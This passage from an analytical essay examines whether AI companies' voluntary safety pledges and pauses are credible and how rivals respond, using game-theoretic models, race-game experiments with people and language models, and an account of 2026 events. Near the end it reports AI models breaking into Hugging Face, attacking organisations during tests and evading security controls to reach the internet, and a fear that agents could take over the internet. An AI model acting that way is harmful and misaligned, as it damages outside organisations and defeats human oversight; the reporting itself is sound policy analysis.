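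thezvi's post collects evidence that Anthropic's staff encouraged the stronger reading. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic can't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. He also thinks they benefited, because the policy made working there more acceptable to people worried about AI. This is one man's recollection of private conversations, but Hubinger's comments are public.

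Karnofsky, who developed the idea of such policies with the evaluation organisation METR, replies that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his core goals. Other supporters did count on pauses. A 2023 forum essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, argued that such policies reduced risk partly by making a pause more likely, but that voluntary policies could not replace regulation. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted METR's original promise to delay development "if needed" and thought it odd to read this as applying only if others delayed too.

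Few of the critics thought Anthropic should pause just because it had said it would. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and agreed with abandoning it, but still wanted the company to face consequences for breaking its promise. thezvi took a similar view and praised Anthropic for announcing the change before any breach.

Anthropic kept the less demanding part of its promise. Without waiting for rivals, it built the ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it reported that the burden was reasonable. It withdrew the pause commitment before it reached the levels where pausing could have set it back by years.

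### How companies score on their other commitments

Most voluntary commitments require much less of a company than a pause would. In July 2023 seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangers and labelling AI-generated content, and nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) scored all sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric for each commitment.

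OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, while the average was just over 50 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on this measure, and the average was 17 per cent, so the other five must have averaged about 54 per cent.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its models, because the researchers could score only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. The scores therefore measure whether an outsider can confirm that a company kept its word, which is also what a rival needs to know. But they don't show how companies behave when keeping a promise would mean a large sacrifice, because none of the eight commitments required a company to train fewer models or train them later.

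The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, publishes an index in which independent experts grade AI companies' safety practices. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got more than a D for its plans to control AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Because the experts grade the quality of a company's practices rather than whether it keeps its promises, a company could keep modest promises and still get a low grade.

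### The price of holding back Mythos

In the month it withdrew its general promise, Anthropic was holding back a finished model, Mythos. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by withholding Mythos from February to June.

Anthropic withheld the model because of the danger of cyberattacks, which were never a formal category in its scaling policy. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the policy no longer mentions them. The company therefore showed restraint that no written pledge required.

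Anthropic is the only source for how much of a lead it gave up by delaying the model's release. Outsiders could see that most customers were unable to buy the model until the summer, but not when it was ready for release. The size of the lead also depends on what rivals had built but not yet released, which even Anthropic can only estimate. Anthropic made its estimate months after the event and had an interest in the result.

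Anthropic's share prospectus is somewhat better evidence of its willingness to accept commercial disadvantages, because a company can face legal action for false statements to investors. In it, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. But companies tend to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, and this warning gives no figure for what holding back Mythos cost. Anthropic could make such claims easier to check by having an outside evaluator record the date a model is ready and publish that date once the model is on sale.

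The restraint also leaked. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

### Why companies accept limits

A company can accept a limit that protects itself without any assurance from rivals. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it would treat model weights as core intellectual property. Stronger security makes it harder for terrorists to obtain a dangerous model and for competitors to copy an expensive one. A company also has its own reasons to filter dangerous requests, since it would face lawsuits and lose customers if its model helped someone commit a massacre. Such limits are likely to last because they serve the company's interests, but that also makes them little evidence of what the company would sacrifice for others.

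Managers may also want a rule that binds their own organisation. Karnofsky says that making Anthropic's models resistant to misuse required engineers to build filters into the company's products, other staff to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, and partners selling the models to use the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but the scaling policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without something like it.

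A pledge can do this even if no outsider believes it. It can also misdirect effort. Karnofsky worries that the policy led the company to work too much on guarding model weights and too little on ordinary security.

Pressure from employees and concern for reputation are less stable motives. Google's staff got the company to end a military contract and make a pledge in 2018, but they did not prevent it from withdrawing the pledge seven years later. A pledge made to satisfy employees is secure only if they are willing to leave when the company drops it, and that may depend on whether competitors have better rules.

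Companies may also limit themselves in the hope of shaping the law. Anthropic wanted its policy to become an industry standard and then a model for legislation. It reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and that California, New York and the European Union later began to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. But the laws Anthropic describes focused more on publishing plans than on pausing development, so rivals remained free to continue when Anthropic would have had to stop.

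A developer with a comfortable lead also risks less by holding back, which is why Anthropic still promises to delay if it is well ahead. This motive produces less restraint when the race is closer.

### What makes them withdraw

Keeping a limit can become more expensive after a company has accepted it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that in the eleven months to August 2026 Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing capacity, much of it for years ahead. A company with such contracts needs rapidly growing revenue, and investors buy its shares expecting that growth. Anthropic listed on the stock market that November, in an offering that Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion.

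Anthropic delayed a training run shortly before it listed, so Rosenbacke and colleagues overstate the case when they conclude that this capital prevents the companies from slowing down. A company can also use its chips during a pause to serve customers or do safety research, so it doesn't lose everything it has paid for them. But Anthropic promised in 2023 to arrange its finances so that it could afford to stop, and long contracts for computing capacity make that promise harder to keep.

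Rivals' releases add to the pressure on a company that is holding back, because they take its customers and weaken its belief that holding back makes anyone safer. The clauses that Anthropic adopted in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 made the second effect a formal reason to lower safeguards. A careless company can then weaken its competitors' standards as well as its own, though OpenAI's condition that it remain more protective than the rival limits this.

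Politics added to the pressure. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that governments had been slow to act on safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and economic growth. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. A company can bear a temporary disadvantage if it expects a law to bind its rivals soon, but this becomes much harder if the law never comes.

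### How antitrust law favours acting alone

Competition law treats a company that stops by itself differently from companies that agree to stop together. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually skip this weighing and condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, because such agreements are so likely to be harmful.

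Felstead applies these rules to the coordinated pausing schemes that Alaga and Schuett proposed. A developer that pauses on its own, with no express or implied agreement, runs little legal risk. Rivals that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk, because a court could regard it as an agreement to restrict output. If all the developers hired the same auditor, one company's failed test would still stop another company's work, but they would have a better case that the court should weigh the benefits. Developers would be legally safe if the law required them to pause.

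OpenAI's Charter is only partly a unilateral pledge. OpenAI could stop competing with another project on its own, but it could hardly assist the project without the other company's consent. The two companies would then have an agreement under which one of them left the market.

No court has ruled on a safety pause, so companies can't be sure how much legal risk they face. A government's promise not to prosecute would not remove that risk, because state attorneys-general and private parties can also sue. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 which forms of safety cooperation were allowed, and that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may deter companies.

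An assurance contract carries more legal risk than a unilateral pledge because it is an agreement between competitors. The law therefore pushes companies towards unilateral pledges, which are the hardest kind to sustain because they leave the pledging company at a disadvantage if nobody follows.

Anthropic's commitments of February 2026 suggest a way around this. Each company could publish its own policy of matching the safeguards it observed in others, without making any agreement. If several did, the result would resemble an assurance contract. But the companies would have to write their policies independently, since a court could infer an agreement from private discussions. Public invitations also carry some legal risk. The Federal Trade Commission has taken action against companies that invited rivals to compete less, even when no rival accepted, so a company following Osgood's advice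 to announce each step and invite a response would want legal advice first.

### What a withdrawal does to the next pledge

A withdrawn pledge lowers the prior with which a rival judges the next one. In the earlier example, Birch gave Alder a 0.4 chance of being sincere, and a pledge had to have a likelihood ratio above 3 to persuade it. Suppose Birch now learns that Alder once withdrew a similar pledge as competition increased, and thinks that 20 per cent of sincere companies and 80 per cent of insincere ones would have done so. Its estimate falls to

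(0.4 × 0.2) / (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.08 / 0.56 ≈ 0.14

Alder's next pledge would need a likelihood ratio above 12 to persuade Birch to stop training. The expensive pledge that persuaded Birch before had a ratio of 4.5. The same pledge would now raise Birch's estimate only to 0.43, so Birch would keep training.

The damage is smaller if the old pledge was a mistake that most sincere companies would have corrected. If 60 per cent of them would have withdrawn it, Birch's estimate falls only to a third. The dispute over Anthropic is largely about how high that percentage is. Karnofsky wants people to judge the change on its merits, whereas critics see a pattern. Ruben Bloom, whom thezvi quotes, says Anthropic employees assured him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier of AI, and that when Anthropic abandoned this assurance, the scaling policy became the new one.

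The damage can also spread to other companies. Anthropic had a stronger reputation for caution than most of its rivals, so people who saw it give up a promise under pressure had reason to expect less of the others. Williams and Freund fear that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own. thezvi now puts more hope in a company taking a stand today than in a promise to take one later.

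Williams and Freund nevertheless came to see the revision more favourably. As they see it, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause when the time came, or dropped it and explained why. They preferred the third option because relying on the escape clause would have tempted the company to understate the danger of its own models. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so in their view the world lost little when the company dropped the promise.

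Their argument depends on those being the only options, but they themselves suggest that Anthropic could have made more unconditional promises that were easy enough to keep, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or a board vote before it releases highly capable models. It could also have made the weaker promise in 2023. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious policy if he had known how people would react to changes.

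A rival has more reason to match a pledge if it can rely on the other developer to announce any withdrawal. Birch's trust threshold in the assurance game was 2/3 because it stood to lose 2 points if Alder cheated and gain 1 if Alder was honest. If Birch could rely on Alder to announce that it was resuming, Birch could resume too and might lose only half a point. The threshold would then fall to 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 1/3, and Birch could match Alder's pause even if it thought Alder would probably resume before the six months were up.

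For this to work, the announcement has to come early enough for the rival to react. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish changes on or before the day they take effect, and it published version 3.0 on the day itself. Anthropic had not yet reached the thresholds in question, so nobody had relied on a pause that then failed to happen. But the rule would also allow the company to drop a promise and start the training run on the same day. Ninety days' notice before weakening any safeguard would be a small burden for a company that meant to keep its word, and a rival that had also stopped would have time to restart.

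## Whether rivals slow down when one developer does

Suppose Alder has slowed its training and Birch is certain of it. Birch then has to choose the speed that suits it best now that Alder is slower, which game theorists call its best response. It might slow down too, carry on as before or speed up.

### Complements and substitutes

Restraint is a strategic complement if one developer's restraint makes restraint more attractive to its rivals, and a strategic substitute if it makes racing more profitable for them.

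In the assurance game, restraint is a complement, because Birch prefers to hold back only if Alder does. Restraint is also a complement in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, because Alder's restraint reduces what Birch gains by racing, but not by enough to make Birch stop. If Birch could choose any speed between racing and holding back, it might slow down a little.

For an example of substitutes, suppose a disaster is likely only if both companies race. If Alder races, Birch gets 0 by racing and 1 by holding back. If Alder holds back, Birch gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. So Birch races only if Alder holds back.

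When Alder slows down, Birch can win the market more easily and faces less danger from Alder's models. Economists studied the second effect in pollution long before anyone modelled AI companies.

### How one country's emission cuts can backfire

In 1991 the economist Michael Hoel analysed what happens when one country cuts its emissions of a pollutant that harms everyone. Suppose two countries each gain 12e − e²/2 from their own emissions e, and each suffers damage of E²/4 from the total E. An extra unit of emissions then brings a country 12 − e in benefits and E/2 in damage. Each country emits up to the point where these are equal, which gives

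e = 8 − (the other country's emissions)/3

Both countries emit 6, for a total of 12. If the first cuts its emissions to 3, the second raises its own to 7. The total falls to 10 instead of 9, so the second country's response cancels a third of the cut.

In this example, damage grows faster than emissions, so once the first country cuts back, an extra unit of emissions does less harm and the second country emits more. If every unit did the same harm whatever the total, the second country would not respond.

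Hoel also showed that a unilateral cut can lead to higher total emissions if the countries later negotiate. In the example, the best joint agreement is for both to emit 4, which gives each country 24 instead of the 18 it gets without a deal. But if the first country has committed to emitting 3, the second gets 34.5 without a deal. It would refuse an agreement for both to emit 4, and total emissions would stay at 10 instead of falling to 8. The first country could offer compensation, but after paying enough to secure agreement it would be left with at most 13.5, less than the 18 it had before it acted.

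An AI company that pauses before negotiations could weaken its position in the same way if its rival is content with the status quo. The analogy is incomplete, however, because countries are not competing to emit first.

### A race for a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models N laboratories competing for commercial leadership. Each decides what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A larger share gets a laboratory to a very advanced level of AI sooner, which improves its odds of winning, but also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out every laboratory's value.

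The prize is the extra value the winner gains. The stake is what each laboratory is worth if there is no catastrophe, whether or not it wins. If all N laboratories start at the same speed and one slows slightly, the others slow only if the prize divided by the stake is greater than N(N − 2). If the ratio is smaller, they speed up. The table shows the smallest prize that would make rivals slow down, using an invented stake of $500 billion.

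| Laboratories | Prize must exceed | With a stake of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | Any prize is enough |
| 3 | 3 times the stake | $1.5 trillion |
| 4 | 8 times the stake | $4 trillion |
| 5 | 15 times the stake | $7.5 trillion |

The rule comes from how much a laboratory gains by being slightly faster. If its chance of winning is p, the gain is proportional to

p(1 − p) × prize / (stake + p × prize)

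The formula includes p(1 − p) because a head start improves a laboratory's chances most when they are close to even. It divides by the laboratory's total expected value because speeding up puts all of that value at risk.

Suppose there are three laboratories and the prize is 3 times the stake. Each has a one-third chance of winning, and the formula gives 0.333. A slight slowdown by Alder barely changes that figure, because the ratio is exactly at the threshold. If Alder drops out of contention, the other two each have a one-half chance and the figure falls to 0.3. They slow down because they have less to gain from speed.

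With four laboratories and the same prize, each starts with a one-quarter chance and the formula gives 0.321. If Alder drops out, the remaining three each have a one-third chance and the figure rises to 0.333. Alder's withdrawal brings them closer to even odds, where a head start helps more, so they want to go faster. If the prize were 10 times the stake, the figure would fall from 0.536 to 0.513, and they would slow down.

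In Gan's model, the size of the danger doesn't affect whether rivals slow down or speed up. Gan assumes that each laboratory's danger adds to a common total so that Alder's slowdown raises Birch's chance of survival by the same proportion whatever speed Birch chooses. That added safety therefore gives Birch no reason to prefer one speed to another. In Hoel's model, by contrast, the first country's cut makes the second country's emissions less harmful.

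Gan also estimated the effect of limiting one laboratory, using a scenario with three laboratories and a prize of 3 times the stake. At first each laboratory spends 50 per cent of its computing power on making AI more capable, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent. The table compares limiting one laboratory with a common rule that limits all three.

| Limit on research share | Rivals' share if one laboratory adopts it | Risk if one adopts it | Risk if all adopt it | Share of the common rule's benefit from one laboratory |
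|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

Even an almost complete stop by one laboratory therefore achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would. Most of that benefit comes from the laboratory's own restraint. If its rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk would still have fallen to about 61 per cent, and their slowdown lowers it by only another 4 points.

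Laboratories would find it hard to keep a common rule voluntarily. In this scenario, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger 33 times as much as the laboratories would require if they decided jointly. It requires more because it counts only its own share of the added danger and fears losing the prize.

These figures illustrate a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that laboratories would race at the assumed speed. With four laboratories, all are already at the model's maximum research share, so the others could not speed up if one withdrew. Each laboratory in the model also chooses one research share for the whole race, so Birch can't slow down for a month to see what Alder does.

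Gan's results also suggest that a leader can reduce risk by sharing safety techniques, although rivals may use part of the improvement to go faster. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept their original speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the laboratories would respond by raising their research share from 50 to 61 per cent, so the risk would fall only to 66 per cent.

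If every laboratory immediately published its discoveries about how to make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, laboratories would delay publication or keep some findings secret, and foreign competitors could read whatever the laboratories published.

### Rivals that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can pause, race or move at any speed in between, and can change speed at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than a company can race. A disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced company goes beyond what that knowledge can handle.

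Fudenberg and Koh describe a pair of strategies called the pacing profile. A company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may race past the safe level, then pauses until either its rival or safety knowledge catches up. Once the companies are tied at the safe level, both advance only as fast as safety knowledge does. If they are tied but too far past the safe level, they race, because waiting for safety knowledge to catch up would take too long.

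Even if Birch intends to slow down once it catches up with Alder, it races at full speed until then. Outsiders who judge Alder's pause a failure because Birch kept training in the first few months might therefore be judging too soon.

The pacing profile is an equilibrium, meaning that neither company can gain by departing from it alone, if the danger is high enough. Three quantities determine how high:

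- g is the speed at which safety knowledge advances, where racing has a speed of 1.
- α is the rate at which a company's profits grow with its own capability.
- β is the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability grows.

Pacing is an equilibrium if the rate of disaster from racing is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth in profits that both companies give up by pacing together. If the danger increases during the race, the relevant rate is the constant one that would make racing equally valuable. Racing is also an equilibrium unless the rate is above (1 − g)α. This threshold is higher because a company that slows alone gives up more growth than companies that slow together.

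In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, g is 1/2, α is 2 and β is 1. The two cut-offs are therefore 0.5 and 1. The rate of disaster is 0.9, so both pacing and racing are equilibria. The example starts with one company slightly ahead and exactly at the edge of safety. The leader's total profits, in units of its initial profit rate, depend on what its rival does after catching up:

| Leader's choice | Rival's response | Leader's payoff |
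|---|---|---|
| Race at once | Races | 0.345 |
| Slow down | Slows down after catching up | 0.370 |
| Slow down | Keeps racing, so the leader resumes | 0.340 |

The leader loses little by trying to slow down, because it can start racing again as soon as its rival goes past the safe level. On these figures, its trust threshold is therefore about 17 per cent, far below the 2/3 in the original assurance game. But the leader can expect the full gain of 0.025 only if its rival is certain to join in, and the model doesn't determine which of the two equilibria the companies will choose.

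The low threshold depends on the leader seeing immediately what its rival does. Suppose instead that companies can hide their progress until they release a model, and that the rate of disaster is a constant 0.9 beyond the safe level. If both companies start from the same position, pacing is worth 0.4 to each. A company that cheats gets 0.345 if its rival notices immediately and 0.417 if its rival never notices, so cheating becomes worthwhile if the rival takes long enough to notice. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten this delay by reporting on models before release.

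Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain in this model. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cut-offs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant rate of 0.9, racing would no longer be an equilibrium. A company that paces in Fudenberg and Koh's model speeds up as safety improves, because it follows the safe level, so this result need not conflict with Gan's finding that laboratories speed up when safety research improves. Unlike Gan's laboratories, though, the company has a definite level to follow, which both companies know. Real developers disagree about what is safe, so Birch could go past the level that Alder respects and sincerely claim to be pacing.

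### What sanctions add

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studies a race in which developers can punish a broken promise. Two developers compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Cutting corners saves money and makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but risks a setback in which it loses everything.

If the probability of the setback is below 1/3, both developers do better by taking the risk. If it is above about 0.78, careful development prevails without any help. Between those figures, both would do better by being careful, but those who cut corners have the advantage in the race.

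Han and colleagues then let developers make a conditional pledge to safety before the race. The pledge takes effect only if both agree. Punishing a developer that breaks it slows both developers. Suppose punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the careful developer by 0.3. The cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and the careful developer's from 1 to 0.7, so the careful developer is now faster. If punishing slowed the careful developer by 1 as well, that developer would stop. In the simulations, cheats appeared when punishing slowed the punisher this much.

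At the lower levels of risk where the race rewards cutting corners, the most successful strategy was to commit, punish those who broke their commitment, and race against anyone who refused to commit. Developers that were careful regardless of what their rivals did became the most common only at higher risk. Sanctions therefore allowed careful development to survive in races where unconditional restraint would not have. Punishment by an outside institution had a similar effect, without slowing the developer that had kept its word.

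In the model, a setback harms only the developer that took the risk, so the results are less informative about catastrophes that would affect everyone. The model also has 100 developers that gradually copy whichever strategies do best. A handful of AI companies can't learn that way, since they may run the race only once.

### When stopping is in a state's own interest

In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state may pause even without sanctions, because it fears losing control of superintelligence. A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The harm from that catastrophe is expressed as a multiple of the benefit of a safe victory, so a value of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

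The formulas give the cost at which each state would pause. The table assumes that the winner takes everything and that technological uncertainty is low. In the unequal case, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states behave alike.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two equal states | Cost above 1.6 | Cost above 8.9 |
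| Leader | At any cost | Cost above 1.4 |
| Laggard | Cost above 3.6 | Cost above 16.4 |

In this model, every state needs less fear of catastrophe to join a pause than to pause alone, so one state's restraint makes others more willing to pause. But the response to a unilateral pause depends on which state makes it. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races to overtake it. If the harm is set at 5, the leader still pauses and the laggard follows, because it no longer thinks the chance of overtaking is worth the danger. Two equal states facing a harm of 5 would each pause only if confident that the other would.

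A clear lead can therefore make a joint pause easier to reach if the laggard is frightened enough. More uncertainty about the technology also helps. If the uncertainty doubles, the level of harm at which one of two equal states would pause alone falls from 8.9 to about 2.2, because extra speed then has less effect on who wins.

A pause in this model is closer to very careful development than to a halt, since a state that pauses while an equal rival races still has about an 18 per cent chance of winning. If pausing meant giving up any chance of winning, states would need to fear a catastrophe more before they paused alone. In the model, both states also choose only once and consider a catastrophe equally bad, though real states may disagree about how bad it would be.

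### What people did in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people respond to a rival's choices. They recruited participants online and paired them in a race. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5. Players could see each other's previous move, progress and accumulated risk.

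Unsafe development also paid more in every round, whatever the opponent did. A player who chose it against a safe opponent got 2.4, while the opponent got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100, but might then lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

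*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results and compares them with language models' choices. In a planned comparison, the experimenters found no clear difference between the two higher levels of risk. A theoretical model in which players copy successful strategies had predicted unsafe choices 98 per cent of the time at a maximum risk of 60 per cent, and 2 per cent of the time at 90 per cent. In practice, people's choices depended more on what had happened earlier in the race.

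Players were more likely to act unsafely if their opponent had just done so, and also if they were behind. In a statistical model of their choices, the opponent's previous move accounted for 48 per cent of the predictive weight. This suggests that one player's restraint encouraged the other's. It also suggests that a leader who slows down may make a rival act more safely in two ways, by setting an example and by letting the rival catch up. But if the rival then overtakes, the former leader is behind and may be tempted to act unsafely.

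This evidence is weaker than a test in which the experimenters control the opponent. The researchers found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards, and two players may become more cautious together because both noticed the growing risk. Only the winner could suffer a setback, so the game does not show how people respond when a rival's speed endangers them too.

### What language models did in the same game

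Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did so 33 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. The human average was 56 per cent.

The strongest predictor of behaviour also differed between models. It was the opponent's last move for Claude Sonnet 5, with 51 per cent of the weight, the gap in progress for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two of the Gemini models. A developer's restraint might therefore influence an AI system built on one model but have little effect on a system built on another.

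Races with three to five players gave less consistent results. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last, much like the people who cut corners when behind. But when the researchers told it to play a risk-taking executive, the pattern reversed, and it was unsafe 63 per cent of the time when leading and 50 per cent when last.

A model's choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. When Pham and colleagues checked this with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The replication is therefore better evidence of how much models differ than of how AI companies would behave.

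### When one player contributes first

Public-goods experiments isolate the effect of a good example more cleanly. A typical version is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Each player has 20 tokens, and every token put into a common fund pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. A player who contributes all 20 gets 8 back and loses 12, while each of the others gains 8.

In some experiments, one player contributes first and the others see the amount before they decide. Güth, Levati, Sutter and van der Heijden reported in 2007 that groups with such a leader contributed more than groups without one, although the leader's contribution should make no difference to a purely selfish follower. The effect was stronger if the leader could also exclude other players, which fits Han and colleagues' result that sanctions support restraint.

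Moxnes and van der Heijden tested a closer parallel to AI development in 2003. Their players could profit from an investment that harmed everyone else. When a leader went first and set a good example, followers invested somewhat less in the harmful option, but the effect was small.

People therefore follow a good example to some extent, even when it costs them money. This is a reason to expect rivals to respond slightly better than models of selfish companies predict. But these players, like those in the experiments described earlier, had no company or investors to protect.

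### Which facts decide the response

The number of rivals is the easiest to measure. In Gan's model, when one of two equal laboratories slows down, the other always does too, but with five laboratories, the others slow only if the prize is more than 15 times the stake. The count should include only developers with a realistic chance of winning. The prize and the stake are harder to measure, but investors' valuations could give a rough idea. If a company would lose most of its value by coming second, the ratio of prize to stake is high.

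The size of the lead affects both whether and when a rival responds. A rival that is far behind must fear catastrophe more before it will join a pause, and even a willing one may race until it has caught up. If Alder leads Birch by four months, the first four months of Alder's pause will reveal little about whether Birch would match it. Birch's spending plans for the following year would be more informative.

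The effect of shared risk depends on how large the danger is and how one developer's danger combines with another's. If most of the danger comes from the most advanced model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, Alder's pause protects nobody once Birch overtakes Alder. Birch can then stay safe only by slowing down itself, and it will if the danger is great enough. If the danger is serious only when several developers race at once, Alder's pause makes it safer for Birch to race. If each developer adds its own separate danger, as in Gan's model, Alder's pause can affect Birch's choice only by changing the prize.

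Safety researchers could help establish which of these descriptions is most accurate. For example, they could study whether an accident at Birch becomes more likely when Alder is racing too, perhaps because Birch then shortens its tests. If so, Alder's pause would make Birch's next model less dangerous, and Birch might therefore build it sooner.

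## How the slowdowns by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 were received

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their work while competing for the lead in AI. Their rivals then had to choose whether to slow down too, carry on or speed up, and they knew much less about one another than the players in the models do.

### From the first pauses to the White House Accord

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar admissions by Anthropic on 30 July, Meta on 5 August and Google on 18 September that their models had attacked other organisations during tests. OpenAI paused some of its training in August. Anthropic stopped some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (training through rewards),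 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to slow down. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those that attacked Hugging Face, but were more capable, could take over the entire internet. He had seen little sense in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weaker models of the time. He now thought that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as their developers intend could greatly reduce the risk.

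Amodei's plan began with embedded evaluators. Each leading company would give an outside team "ongoing, employee-like access" to check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess models during and after training. Anthropic pledged in September to do this unilaterally, but Amodei left limits on the speed of development to agreements among companies in democracies, and later with authoritarian governments. He noted that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

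Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and supported giving independent evaluators access, according to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Proposes Limits on AI Intelligence to Ensure Human Control*. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models after one got around security controls and reached the internet without permission, as Lotz reported. On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

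The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, agreeing to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

### The terms of 30 November

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei published his second essay, which announced three limits on Anthropic's own work.

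| What Anthropic limits | Terms | Exemptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | Starts in January instead of November, at least six weeks late | Smaller research projects continue. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January |
| Research use of new models | No model that advances the frontier may help improve later models' capabilities for 14 days after its training | Alignment, security and other safety work |
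| General release of some newer models | On hold | Ends when Anthropic is better at detecting misuse |

Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he acknowledged in a note to the essay that the continuing research would make up for part of the delay, though by no means all of it. He called the 14-day wait an experiment and asked Congress to require a longer one, of 60 to 90 days, from every frontier developer.

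A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and letting developers relax the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what its models were doing.

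Altman and Brockman suggested measuring capability with perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next word of a text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct word a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI's figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

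The proposal did not specify a first limit, a body to check compliance or a penalty. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that Altman called it a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. The proposal may not have been a reply to Amodei, since Pachocki had presented the perplexity idea on 22 November, eight days before either essay.

### Whether outsiders could believe in the delay

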